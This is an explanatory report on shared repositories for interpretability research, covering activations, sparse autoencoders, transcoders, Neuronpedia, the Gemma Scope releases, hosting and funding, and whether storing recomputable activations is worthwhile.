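# Shared repositories of model activations and features for interpretability research

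## What would a shared interpretability repository hold?

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network gets from its input to its output. With language models, they run text through a model, record the numbers it computes along the way, called activations, and look for structure in them. They also train small auxiliary networks that break an activation into more intelligible parts, called features, and write short labels describing what each feature responds to. The activations, auxiliary networks, features and labels all take computing time to produce, and other groups could often use them.

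A shared repository would be a maintained public store that accepts material such as model activations and features, describes it in a standard way, keeps its versions separate and makes it available to others. Whether the field should build one is an open question. The answer may differ by type of material, because sizes range from a short text label to recorded activations that can fill a data centre's disks.

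### Where activations come from

Take the sentence "The agency released a report" and GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small enough to run on a laptop. The model first cuts the text into tokens, here five of them, one per word. It looks each token up in a table and gets back a vector of 768 numbers. Those vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "released" can come to reflect who did the releasing. A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it on (the formulas leave out some rescaling):

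x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running total is called the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Earlier layers pass information to later ones only through this stream. After the twelfth layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

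An activation is one such vector, at one place in the network, for one token. Recording the residual stream once per layer for the five-word sentence produces 60 activations, or 46,080 numbers. Even in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each residual-stream activation has 2,304 numbers, according to the settings listed in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

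A repository has to specify exactly where in the network each activation was recorded. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recorded activations at three places in each layer of the Gemma 2 models: the attention output before its last linear step, the MLP output after a normalization step, and the residual stream after the MLP. Anyone who records the MLP output just before the normalization gets different numbers, though both recordings could be called "MLP output".

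In TransformerLens, a widely used library, a hook point is a named position that passes values through unchanged unless a researcher attaches a function to read or alter them. For example, blocks.5.hook_resid_post refers to the residual stream as it leaves block 5. The same vector is also called blocks.6.hook_resid_pre, as the input to the next block. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, it is blocks.5.hook_out in the library's newer interface.

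The names vary further between libraries. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, notes that Hugging Face's standard model library keeps the layers of GPT-2 under model.transformer.h and those of LLaMA under model.model.layers. An update to that library also changed the output format of Llama and Qwen layers, and many interpretability experiments went wrong without any error message. Dumas' solution is a software layer that renames everything consistently. *MURANO* (2026), a framework for assembling experiments, has its own canonical addresses for model parts, and Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, offers 34 standardized hook points for architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. An archive would have to choose one of these naming standards or translate among them.

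### From an activation to a few features

The individual numbers in an activation mostly can't be interpreted on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper's preferred explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. If this explanation is right, an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very long list.

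A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the list. Its encoder turns an activation x into a sparse code f, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from the code:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is one direction. Together the columns form the dictionary, and there are many more of them than there are numbers in x. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature on this token. During training, the software adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small over billions of activations:

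loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The squared term penalizes bad reconstruction. The other term penalizes total feature strength, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

In a toy example, each activation has four numbers and the dictionary has eight directions, all of length 1. Each direction is also its own encoder row, every entry of b is −2, and c is zero. The activation is x = (2, 2, 2, 5), which is 3 times direction 4 plus 4 times direction 5.

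| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Minus 2 | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | −1.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 7 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | −1.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 8 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Two features out of eight are active. The decoder adds 3 times direction 4 to 3.5 times direction 5 and gets (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 4.75). Each number is off by 0.25, so the squared error is 0.25. With λ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.65, for a loss of 0.90. The code contains the right two directions, but the strength of one is too low. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) observes that real SAEs also tend to underestimate strengths, because the penalty favors smaller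 ones. The paper's TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU variant gives each feature a threshold, zeroes anything below it, and penalizes the number of active features instead of their strength.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. Its input is what enters an MLP, and its decoder has to predict what comes out:

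loss = ‖MLP(x) − (Df + c)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

A per-layer transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can serve as a readable stand-in for the MLP when researchers trace a computation from layer to layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes it from a cross-layer transcoder, which also predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's input and output are both 768 numbers wide, so the weights of a per-layer transcoder and an SAE can have the same shape, and users need a description attached to the file to tell them apart.

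The word "feature" can mean either an element of a dictionary or the concept that the model supposedly represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary elements "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts. Here, "feature" always means an element of a dictionary.

### The kinds of object, from largest to smallest

Raw activations are by far the largest items such a repository would hold. At 32-bit precision, activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes, and the Gemma Scope project saved about 20 pebibytes in all. Researchers can make little sense of activations without an exact record of how they were produced, including the text used, the length at which it was cut off, and how the marker at the start of each document was treated.

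The repository would also hold dictionary weights. An SAE for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features has about 38 million parameters and takes up about 150 megabytes, the same space as 49,000 recorded activations. The weights alone may not be enough to use the SAE. Gao and colleagues centre and rescale every activation before it enters the SAE, and anyone who feeds in unscaled vectors gets the wrong feature strengths. The Gemma Scope team folded the rescaling into the released weights. *Glyph* (2026), an interpretability system for clinical data, includes the normalization statistics with its SAE weights.

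Researchers make feature records by running a dictionary over a body of text and summarizing each feature. A record lists the excerpts on which the feature is strongest, how often it is active, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Neuronpedia, the largest public collection of these records, holds a little over five terabytes of "activations, explanations, and metadata", less than a thousandth the size of the Gemma Scope recordings. Here "activations" mostly means feature strengths on text excerpts (f in the equations). A catalogue that confused these with raw activations would badly mislead people.

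Labels are the smallest, a phrase per feature, usually the work of a language model that has seen the top excerpts.

The repository would also hold derived objects, which researchers build from everything above. The best known is the attribution graph. For one prompt, it shows which features were active and estimates how much each contributed to other features and to the model's next token. The file is small, but it refers to features in specific dictionaries, so it becomes hard to read if those references break or the labels change. Neuronpedia lets users download a graph together with its labels, as announced in its *Fall Update*.

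### One feature page, field by field

Neuronpedia gives every feature its own page. The one below belongs to a dictionary that Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher at the time, trained on GPT-2 small. These are the main fields on Neuronpedia:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | gpt2-small / 3-res-jb / 13329 | Model; layer 3, residual stream, Joseph Bloom; feature number |
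| Explanations | Two labels, by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini | What the feature responds to |
| Configuration | A path to a weights file on Hugging Face | Where the dictionary is |
| Hook point | blocks.3.hook_resid_pre | Residual stream as it enters layer 3 |
| Features | 24,576 | Size of the dictionary |
| Data type | 32-bit floating point | Number format |
| Architecture, activation function | standard, relu | The basic SAE of the equations above |
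| Dataset, context size | OpenWebText, 128 tokens | Text for training the dictionary |
| Prompts (dashboard) | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, OpenWebText | Text for the page's statistics |
| Activations density | 0.034% | Share of tokens on which the feature is active |
| Positive logits | "released" 1.07, " releasing" 0.92, " Releases" 0.91 … | Output tokens it favours |
| Negative logits | "isma" −0.95, "iop" −0.85 … | Output tokens it disfavours |

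The older label is "information or reports that have been released or published". The newer one is narrower and ties the feature to the word "released" itself, so only the older label fits a sentence such as "The ministry published its figures". Readers can check the labels against the feature's top-activating excerpts, which Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* guide lists among the standard parts of a page, along with a box for testing the feature on new text. Readers can also vote on labels, add their own and leave comments, and programs can fetch the whole record as structured data.

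The dashboard's prompts contain about 3.1 million tokens, so if the density comes from those prompts, the feature was active on roughly 1,070 tokens, which is plenty to examine despite the low density. The logit lists warrant more caution because they come from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which skips the nine remaining layers. Most of the favoured tokens are forms of "release", but they also include the fragment "quished" and the raw bytes of a Chinese character.

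Other pages on the same site have different fields. Neuronpedia's page for a Llama 3.1 8B feature has "Hook Name" where the GPT-2 page has "Hook Point". On the Llama page, the architecture is "jumprelu" but the activation function is "relu", and the dictionary's context size is 1,024 tokens although the dashboard used 128. A third page has only the message "No Configuration Found" in place of the settings. A person can work around most of these differences, but someone would have to write the translation by hand for a program that collects thousands of records. Even then, the program couldn't recover the settings missing from the third page.

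### How a repository differs from its neighbours

Groups already often share weights by uploading folders of files to a public host, leaving users to work out which files they need. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) needed one Gemma Scope transcoder per layer but found no official selection, so it selected files by their folder names, which give the average number of active features. The chosen transcoders average about 115 active features at layer 0 and 70 at layer 7. The paper includes the list of files. If it had specified only "the Gemma Scope transcoders", another group trying to follow the same method could have used different ones.

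A feature browser lets people look at features without installing anything. Bricken and colleagues put one online in 2023 for the features of 90 dictionaries. But a researcher who wants to analyse a million features needs the data in bulk. Neuronpedia is the closest thing the field has to a repository, and it offers both a browser and some bulk downloads. Its *API and Exports* page describes programmatic access to everything and complete downloads for some SAEs, with others available on request by email.

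Remote execution gives researchers access to a running model and stores no activations for later users. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that keeps large open models running on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer, and the software converts it into a graph of operations and sends it to the service. The service runs those operations inside the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. The researcher can therefore change an activation partway through the computation and see what the model does next. Stored activations do not allow this, but because they are fixed, two groups can analyse them and know they are working from the same numbers.

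### The strong and the weak proposal

The strong form of the proposal is one common standard and one archive for the whole field. The closest published proposal is by Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Model Science*. They want a shared, structured repository where findings about specific models accumulate, with a common vocabulary for model components and behaviours, some verification of contributions, funding that lasts for many years, and governance independent of any single commercial lab. They suggest that a non-profit consortium run it. Their plan covers findings, such as a documented bias or circuit, and they do not extend it to dictionaries and activations. They also grant that it may be too early to design the platform in detail, and that integrating research communities prematurely can do harm.

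The weak form requires only that many hosts keep their own collections in records similar enough for data to move between them. Neuronpedia took a step in this direction when it released its source code. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how a group can run its own public or private copy, export its features and labels, and have the Neuronpedia team add them to a common pool from which any other copy can import them. So far, this makes records compatible only among copies of one program. Unrelated programs would need an agreed set of fields. Agreeing on one would take less work than creating an institution, but the three feature pages suggest it won't happen automatically.

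If collections are spread across many hosts, one can disappear when its host runs out of money, and nobody else has a duty to preserve it. A single archive could take on that duty, but it would have to commit to a format early, and any flaws in that format would affect everyone who used the archive.

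## What has already been built, and what has it been used for?

Public collections of this kind go back to 2020. The early ones covered neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers. A neuron produces a single number that depends on the input, so researchers can describe it just by running many inputs through the network and recording what the neuron responds to, without training a dictionary first.

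### Collections of neurons

OpenAI's *Microscope* launched in April 2020 with images showing what every neuron responds to in the main layers of eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). The software that makes these images was already public, but covering whole networks can take hundreds of GPU hours. Microscope saved other groups that computation and gave every neuron a web address. In OpenAI's example, a researcher claims that a neuron in the network InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector from an earlier layer. Links to all three neurons let readers check the claim quickly and see exactly which network it is about, which wasn't obvious when there were five versions of InceptionV1.

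OpenAI's researchers said this quick browsing helped them discover high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one. Microscope therefore contributed to at least one finding, though one made by the group that built it. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) quotes the site's stated purpose, which was to provide "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing the same models over the long term. OpenAI's announcement is still online, but it is less clear whether the images are.

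Neuroscope, which Neel Nanda built in 2022, does a similar job for language models. Each neuron has a page showing the texts that activate it most. The site was apparently still online when *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) described it as offering little other information and not keeping up with newer models.

That matters because neurons in many newer models work differently. They compute two numbers from the residual stream, a gate and an input, and multiply them after passing the gate through a function named Swish:

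output = Swish(gate) × input

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gate of 3 and an input of 2 give an output of about 5.7, while a gate of −1 and an input of −2 give only about 0.5. A page that lists the strongest outputs will therefore mostly show texts where both numbers are positive, even if the neuron's behavior is easier to understand when both are negative.

Gerstner and Schütze ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and kept the 16 strongest examples for each combination of signs of a neuron's two numbers. For one neuron in the last layer, both numbers were negative on about 17% of tokens. In the strongest of those examples, the next word usually was "again" or could have been, as after "once". The strongest examples with both numbers positive had no obvious pattern. This is only one neuron, and the researchers already knew from its weights that it was related to "again". Still,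 a Neuroscope page would not have shown the pattern, because its format dates from when most interpretability work assumed simpler neurons. Gerstner and Schütze have put the summary data for all of the model's neurons on Hugging Face, so others can use it to make new pages without running the model on the text again.

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, scored the explanations automatically, and released all of them with their scores. In August 2023 OpenAI added a correction, which is preserved in a copy of the project's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The researchers had run GPT-2 with an optimized version of one mathematical function instead of the original. As a result, half of the activation values for GPT-2 small were off by more than 0.009, and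 one in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. Most of these errors are small, but anyone who had already downloaded the data had to return to the documentation to learn about them.

### Neuronpedia, from labelling game to research platform

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small. It drew on two older collections, OpenAI's data and Neuroscope. Lin then turned the site into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote explanations of neurons, and a language model scored them. The game was meant to collect enough good explanations to train models that could write their own. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and according to Lin, half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

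Lin shut down the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. Joseph Bloom helped refocus the project on researchers who work with dictionaries. Neuronpedia began to host feature pages for them, and in March 2024 it opened an API for querying features and changing a model's behaviour.

When Lin released the source code in March 2025, the public data exceeded 4 terabytes and covered 11 models, with more than 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded feature activations. Preparing the release put most other major changes on hold for two months. Until then, the database structure had changed significantly from week to week, which was workable for a single site but would have caused problems for anyone running a copy. Lin promised to be more cautious with such changes, and hoped that outside researchers would start writing code for the site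 themselves, since each new collaboration took up the small team's time.

By autumn 2026 Neuronpedia listed 40 models. The number of features is less clear. The home page offers a search of over 50 million, but Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report more than 64 million for the Gemma 3 models alone in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. Adding the 60 million from March 2025 would bring the total to over 120 million. A formal archive would probably keep a more exact inventory.

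Neuronpedia has also expanded beyond dictionaries. In May 2026 it added natural language autoencoders, a method from Anthropic that turns activations into text. In June its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a browser for 36,000 attention heads across 37 models. In July the site began offering ready-made "Jacobian lenses" for 36 models and invited people to contribute more. These lenses are another recent tool for reading a model's internal state. A standard written around SAEs in 2024 would have needed several extensions by now.

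### The large dictionary releases

Neuronpedia doesn't train most of the dictionaries it displays. Companies, academic groups and individuals train them and usually upload the weights to Hugging Face. These are four of the best-known sets:

| Release | Publisher | Models | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | Over 400 SAEs in the main release, with more than 30 million features |
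| Llama Scope (2024) | OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs for every layer |
| Goodfire's Llama SAEs (January 2025) | Goodfire, an interpretability company | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One SAE per model, at layers 19 and 50 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270M to 27B | SAEs, transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries |

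*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic of these releases. It has 12 SAEs per layer, trained at the same three places as in the first Gemma Scope. Each place has SAEs in two sizes (about 16,000 and 256,000 features) and two target sparsities (about 10 and 100 features active per token). Each layer also has 8 transcoders, which come in the same sizes and sparsities, with or without an extra linear connection from input to output. The release includes a version of every dictionary for the chat-tuned model, so a researcher studying one layer can choose from about 40 dictionaries. Four layers in each model have still more, including SAEs with a million features.

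The release also includes dictionaries that span several layers. A crosscoder learns one set of features for activations from different layers, so a concept that persists through the network doesn't appear as a new feature in each layer. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of every model, but trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. A cross-layer transcoder's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, because features in each layer need a separate decoder for every later layer.

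For a few settings, the team trained the same dictionary several times from different random starting points. Other groups can compare the results to check how much a feature depends on the starting point. The licence lets anyone reuse the weights if they give credit.

Llama Scope is smaller but covers a model from a different family. One of its records on Neuronpedia, for a feature in layer 19, has the label "phrases indicating collaboration and partnerships", which GPT-4o mini generated. The record points to a weights file that OpenMOSS uploaded, so three organizations contributed to the record, in addition to Meta, which trained the model.

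Goodfire took a narrower approach and picked one layer per model. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports an average of 91 active features per token for the 8B model and 121 for the 70B model. Goodfire trained the SAEs on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, so someone studying how the models handle legal documents or old novels might find few relevant features.

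Different publishers use different file layouts, so most researchers rely on a software library to deal with them, most commonly SAELens. The researcher names a release and a particular dictionary, and the library downloads the weights and loads them in a form that works with the rest of its tools. It also trains new SAEs. Chanin and colleagues say that SAELens belongs to Decode, which also runs Neuronpedia, and that David Chanin is the library's active developer. A dictionary that SAELens can load is much easier for other people to use, so the formats it supports have become a kind of informal standard. Version 6 required some users to adapt their older code and came with a guide for doing so.

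### Who pays, and what happens when a host stops

Large companies paid for the largest dictionaries, and the shared services around them run on grants and donations. Neuronpedia's home page lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund as supporters. Most of these are philanthropic funders with an interest in AI safety. When the site turned to SAEs in early 2024, it had one year of funding from the Long Term Future Fund. Decode also accepts donations from the public. An earlier appeal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, is now closed because Lin considered it out of date.

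Much of the maintenance depends on a few people. Chanin develops SAELens and has trained the SAEs in five of the roughly 35 releases on Neuronpedia. Michael Hanna maintains circuit-tracer, the main public library for attribution graphs. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Clément Dumas develop the software that Neuronpedia now uses to run many of its models. Neuronpedia reported a surge of outside contributions to SAELens in July 2026, which may make the library less dependent on Chanin.

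The Gemma Scope 2 weights were final by late January 2026, but Neuronpedia was still uploading feature pages and labels for some of the models and expected to finish in mid-February. In the meantime, researchers who could run those models could use the weights, but they couldn't yet search for features by description.

In 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service built around the features of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, but it later withdrew as a host. Users could browse a map of the 70B model's features, search for features that matched a behaviour they wanted, and turn them up or down while the model wrote. In Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, researchers asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy while strengthening a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, the model talked like a pirate and still got most of its facts right. At 1.4, every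 factual claim was wrong, but another language model grading the answers for coherence and style still gave high scores.

In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice that the demo interface and the programming interface "have been deprecated". The notice doesn't mention the weights, which Goodfire had put on Hugging Face a year earlier. People who have the weights can repeat the pirate experiment, but they need hardware that can run Llama 3.3 70B. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 140 gigabytes of GPU memory before it has processed any text. They also have to rewrite any code that relied on Goodfire's service.

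By then a second host, Neuronpedia, had already taken on some of this work. *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced feature pages, automatic labels and live queries for Goodfire's 70B dictionary in November 2025, and steering followed later that month. At launch, users could send up to four prompts at a time, each with at most 256 tokens. Neuronpedia could offer these tools because the dictionary's weights were public. The 8B dictionary has no entry of its own in Neuronpedia's list of releases, so its weights seem to be available to download but without a public browser.

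Even this fairly benign case suggests that a repository should treat weights and services separately. Weights are easy to copy and cheap to store, but a service needs GPUs and staff for as long as people want to use it. The parts that only the original host had, such as Goodfire's feature map, are the most likely to be lost.

### What outside groups have done with shared dictionaries

For Gemma 2 2B, circuit-tracer reuses the transcoders that Google DeepMind had released with Gemma Scope. The tool is an open-source version of Anthropic's method for producing attribution graphs, which Anthropic had developed on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, May 2025) introduced it. The method needs a transcoder for every layer of the model,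 so using the existing ones saved them a great deal of training.

In a standard example, Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph suggests that the model gets from Dallas to Texas, then combines "Texas" with "capital". *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a test of this reading on Neuronpedia. The model outputs "Texas" when users suppress the features for "capital", and "Albany", the capital of New York, when they suppress the features for "Texas". Adding a feature for California produces "Sacramento". Lin calls this strong evidence for the proposed circuit but not proof. The prompt also comes from Anthropic's original work, so the result mainly shows that the method also works on an open model with someone else's transcoders.

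Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode followed this up with a joint project, published in August 2025, to reproduce the attribution-graph results and find out which kinds of transcoder work best. In the introduction, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that the field's existing tools are now good enough to answer many questions about models and that researchers should spend more effort using them.

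Several groups had written their own versions of the method by this point. Besides circuit-tracer, EleutherAI had an open library, and Goodfire had an internal version that it used to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. The groups reproduced many of the original findings. Because they used small models, the behaviours were often less interesting than those in Haiku, and parts of the graphs remained impossible to interpret.

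Four teams divided up eleven types of transcoder to compare them, mainly by replacement score. A transcoder never reproduces an MLP's output perfectly, and the graph shows the missing part as an error. The replacement score is the share of influence on the model's output that traces back through features to the words of the prompt rather than to errors. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored moderately higher than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. Adding a linear connection to per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 made them better at reproducing MLP outputs but didn't significantly improve the graphs.

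In one experiment, the teams trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further so that, with all of them in place, the model's predictions would be closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but to the teams' surprise, the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The transcoders imitated the model's behaviour better without giving a better account of how the model produced it. This matters to anyone choosing from a public list of transcoders, because reconstruction error is easy to publish but is an imperfect guide to the quality of the graphs.

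The project also identified a more basic limitation. Other research had found that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but this structure doesn't appear in attribution graphs for addition. The transcoders instead have features that resemble entries in a lookup table, each active for certain combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training encourages transcoders to preserve information but not its geometry. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general.

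These results are useful, but only part of their value comes from shared dictionaries. The teams trained new transcoders for the comparison, so shared code and a sensible division of labour mattered more. The teams were also insiders. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, has eighteen authors, including Gemma Scope 2's lead author, both creators of circuit-tracer, and Lin. The project did produce resources that others can reuse, including cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

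Giuseppe Birardi's work on attribution graphs is closer to independent reuse. A graph can have hundreds of features, and researchers normally sort them by hand into groups with a common meaning. Birardi automated this by testing how features respond to a series of short prompts and grouping them by their behaviour. On questions about US state capitals, the simplified graphs had a replacement score of about 0.54. The groups were easier to interpret than those from a standard method that sorts features by geometric similarity. Birardi also found that features in early layers tend to apply across different prompts, while those in late layers tend to make particular words more likely. The study covers a narrow set of questions, so this difference may not hold elsewhere. Neuronpedia featured the study in November 2025.

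Shared dictionaries have also helped researchers find out when dictionaries aren't worth using. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reached the conclusion in its title by comparing dictionary features, some of them from Gemma Scope transcoders, with parts of the model that need no extra training. AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford's natural language processing group, reported that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at steering models. Neuronpedia hosts AxBench alongside the SAEs. Gerstner and Schütze cite four studies from 2025 in which SAEs didn't always beat simpler methods. Such comparisons are more convincing when the dictionaries come from a well-funded team with a public record of its training, because critics can't easily blame a weak result on a badly trained SAE.

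Other groups have used the shared platforms mainly to publish. Andy Arditi and a collaborator, Chen, reproduced an earlier finding about features linked to a misaligned persona, this time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They put the features from seven layers of each model on Neuronpedia, where others can inspect them and, for Llama, test their effects. Michael J. Kenney, who has a background in the physical sciences, wrote a program that searches attribution graphs for small recurring patterns, a technique from systems biology. The program accepts any graph in Neuronpedia's format (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Kenney could therefore work with existing graphs without learning to make them.

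### Popular tools and scientific results

The platforms' usage figures show plenty of activity but are weak evidence of what anyone learned. For example, users had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by mid-June 2025, about two weeks after the launch, and just over 7,000 by early August. That is more than 300 a day at first and around 40 a day afterwards. Many of the early users were probably trying out a new tool. The later graphs could have come from serious research or from students working through tutorials.

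McDougall and colleagues say they made a second Gemma Scope partly because they were encouraged by the quality of the open-source research that the first made possible. They have an obvious interest in seeing their own work this way, but they also had to justify a large new investment to their employer, so their decision is at least some evidence that the first release was useful.

Most of the scientific gains described above come from reproducing results on new models, or from comparing methods and finding their limits. Both are valuable in a young field. It is harder to name a new fact about language models that researchers would have missed without someone else's dictionary. Birardi's result about early and late layers is a modest candidate. Microscope's high-low frequency detectors are better known, but the collection's own makers discovered them.

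The saving in time and money may be the larger benefit. Circuit-tracer could start with a full set of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, and Birardi could start with finished graphs. Papers rarely report this saving in their results, so a list of discoveries will tend to understate it. AI coding agents may reduce part of the saving. Lin and colleagues observed in April 2026 that building an interpretability tool had become "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". One community project they describe, by Zach Goldfine, gives coding agents a common procedure for repeating published studies, and a first draft repeated an Anthropic study of emotion concepts on six open models. Agents make code cheap, but they don't remove the cost of training a large dictionary. They also produce many more tools and results, and Neuronpedia has opened a public index, Interpretability Explorer, to help people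 keep track of them.

### Do ready-made dictionaries concentrate research on a few models?

Shared resources are concentrated on two model families. Of the 40 models on Neuronpedia's home page, 18 are versions of Google's Gemma, 12 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and only three are Llama models. Both Google and Alibaba have released dictionaries for their own models, so which models researchers can easily study depends partly on which developers support interpretability.

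In circuit tracing, the availability of trained transcoders can influence which models researchers study. At launch, circuit-tracer supported Gemma 2 2B, for which transcoders already existed, and Llama 3.2 1B. Support for Qwen3 4B followed after the Anthropic Fellows trained transcoders for it. When OpenMOSS extended the method to cover attention, Neuronpedia offered the new graphs for only one model, Qwen3 1.7B. A researcher without the means to train transcoders would have had little reason to choose other models.

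Researchers might have studied Gemma 2 2B heavily even without Gemma Scope, because the model is small and freely available. Dictionary makers also have good reason to choose models that are already popular. To separate the effect of a dictionary release from the effect of a model's popularity, researchers would need to count papers on each model before and after the release, and compare them with papers on similar models that have no public dictionaries. Neuronpedia's model list can't settle this because it only shows which models have dictionaries.

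Some concentration on a few models is useful. OpenAI compared Microscope's networks to the model organisms of biology, a few species studied by so many laboratories that their results build on each other. But findings about a 2-billion-parameter model may not apply to much larger ones, as the joint project's less interesting circuits suggest. Since January 2026, circuit-tracer has worked with any model in Hugging Face's standard library if the user writes a short description of how its parts correspond. In April it added support for a set of transcoders that researchers at Meta had trained. Someone still has to train transcoders for any model that lacks them, so which models are easy to study will continue to depend on who is willing to pay for the training and share the results.

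## Is it worth storing activations that can be recomputed?

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have over a trillion parameters in total, which take up around 4 terabytes at four bytes each. To produce them, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, more than 20,000 times the size of the dictionaries. Presumably almost all of that data was activations.

A simple argument against archiving such recordings is that they can be regenerated. An activation depends only on the model's weights, the text, the place in the network and the details of the arithmetic, so anyone with the weights and the text can run the model again and get the same vectors, or very nearly the same. A laboratory that loses a recording from Gemma 2 needs only some GPU time to replace it. Neuroscientists can't replace a lost recording from a mouse, because the animal's brain has changed by the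 time they make a second one. They also capture only part of the brain each time. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract for neuroscientists by the developers of the remote-execution service of that name, states that recording a full brain's activity in fine detail is still unfeasible.

The argument is strong, but GPU time costs money too, and some recordings are impossible for outsiders to repeat.

### How large the recordings are

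Four numbers determine the size of an uncompressed recording:

bytes = tokens × hook points × vector width × bytes per number

The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B is 3,584 numbers wide. At four bytes per number, storing 8 billion tokens from one hook point takes 115 terabytes, or 104 tebibytes, which is close to the roughly 100 that Lieberum and colleagues report. They recorded three places in each of the model's 42 layers and in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. If all three places in a layer are equally wide, the total is about 18 pebibytes, compared with the 17 they report. Longer recordings for some dictionaries, data from the 27B model and a reserve of spare tokens brought the project's total to about 20 pebibytes.

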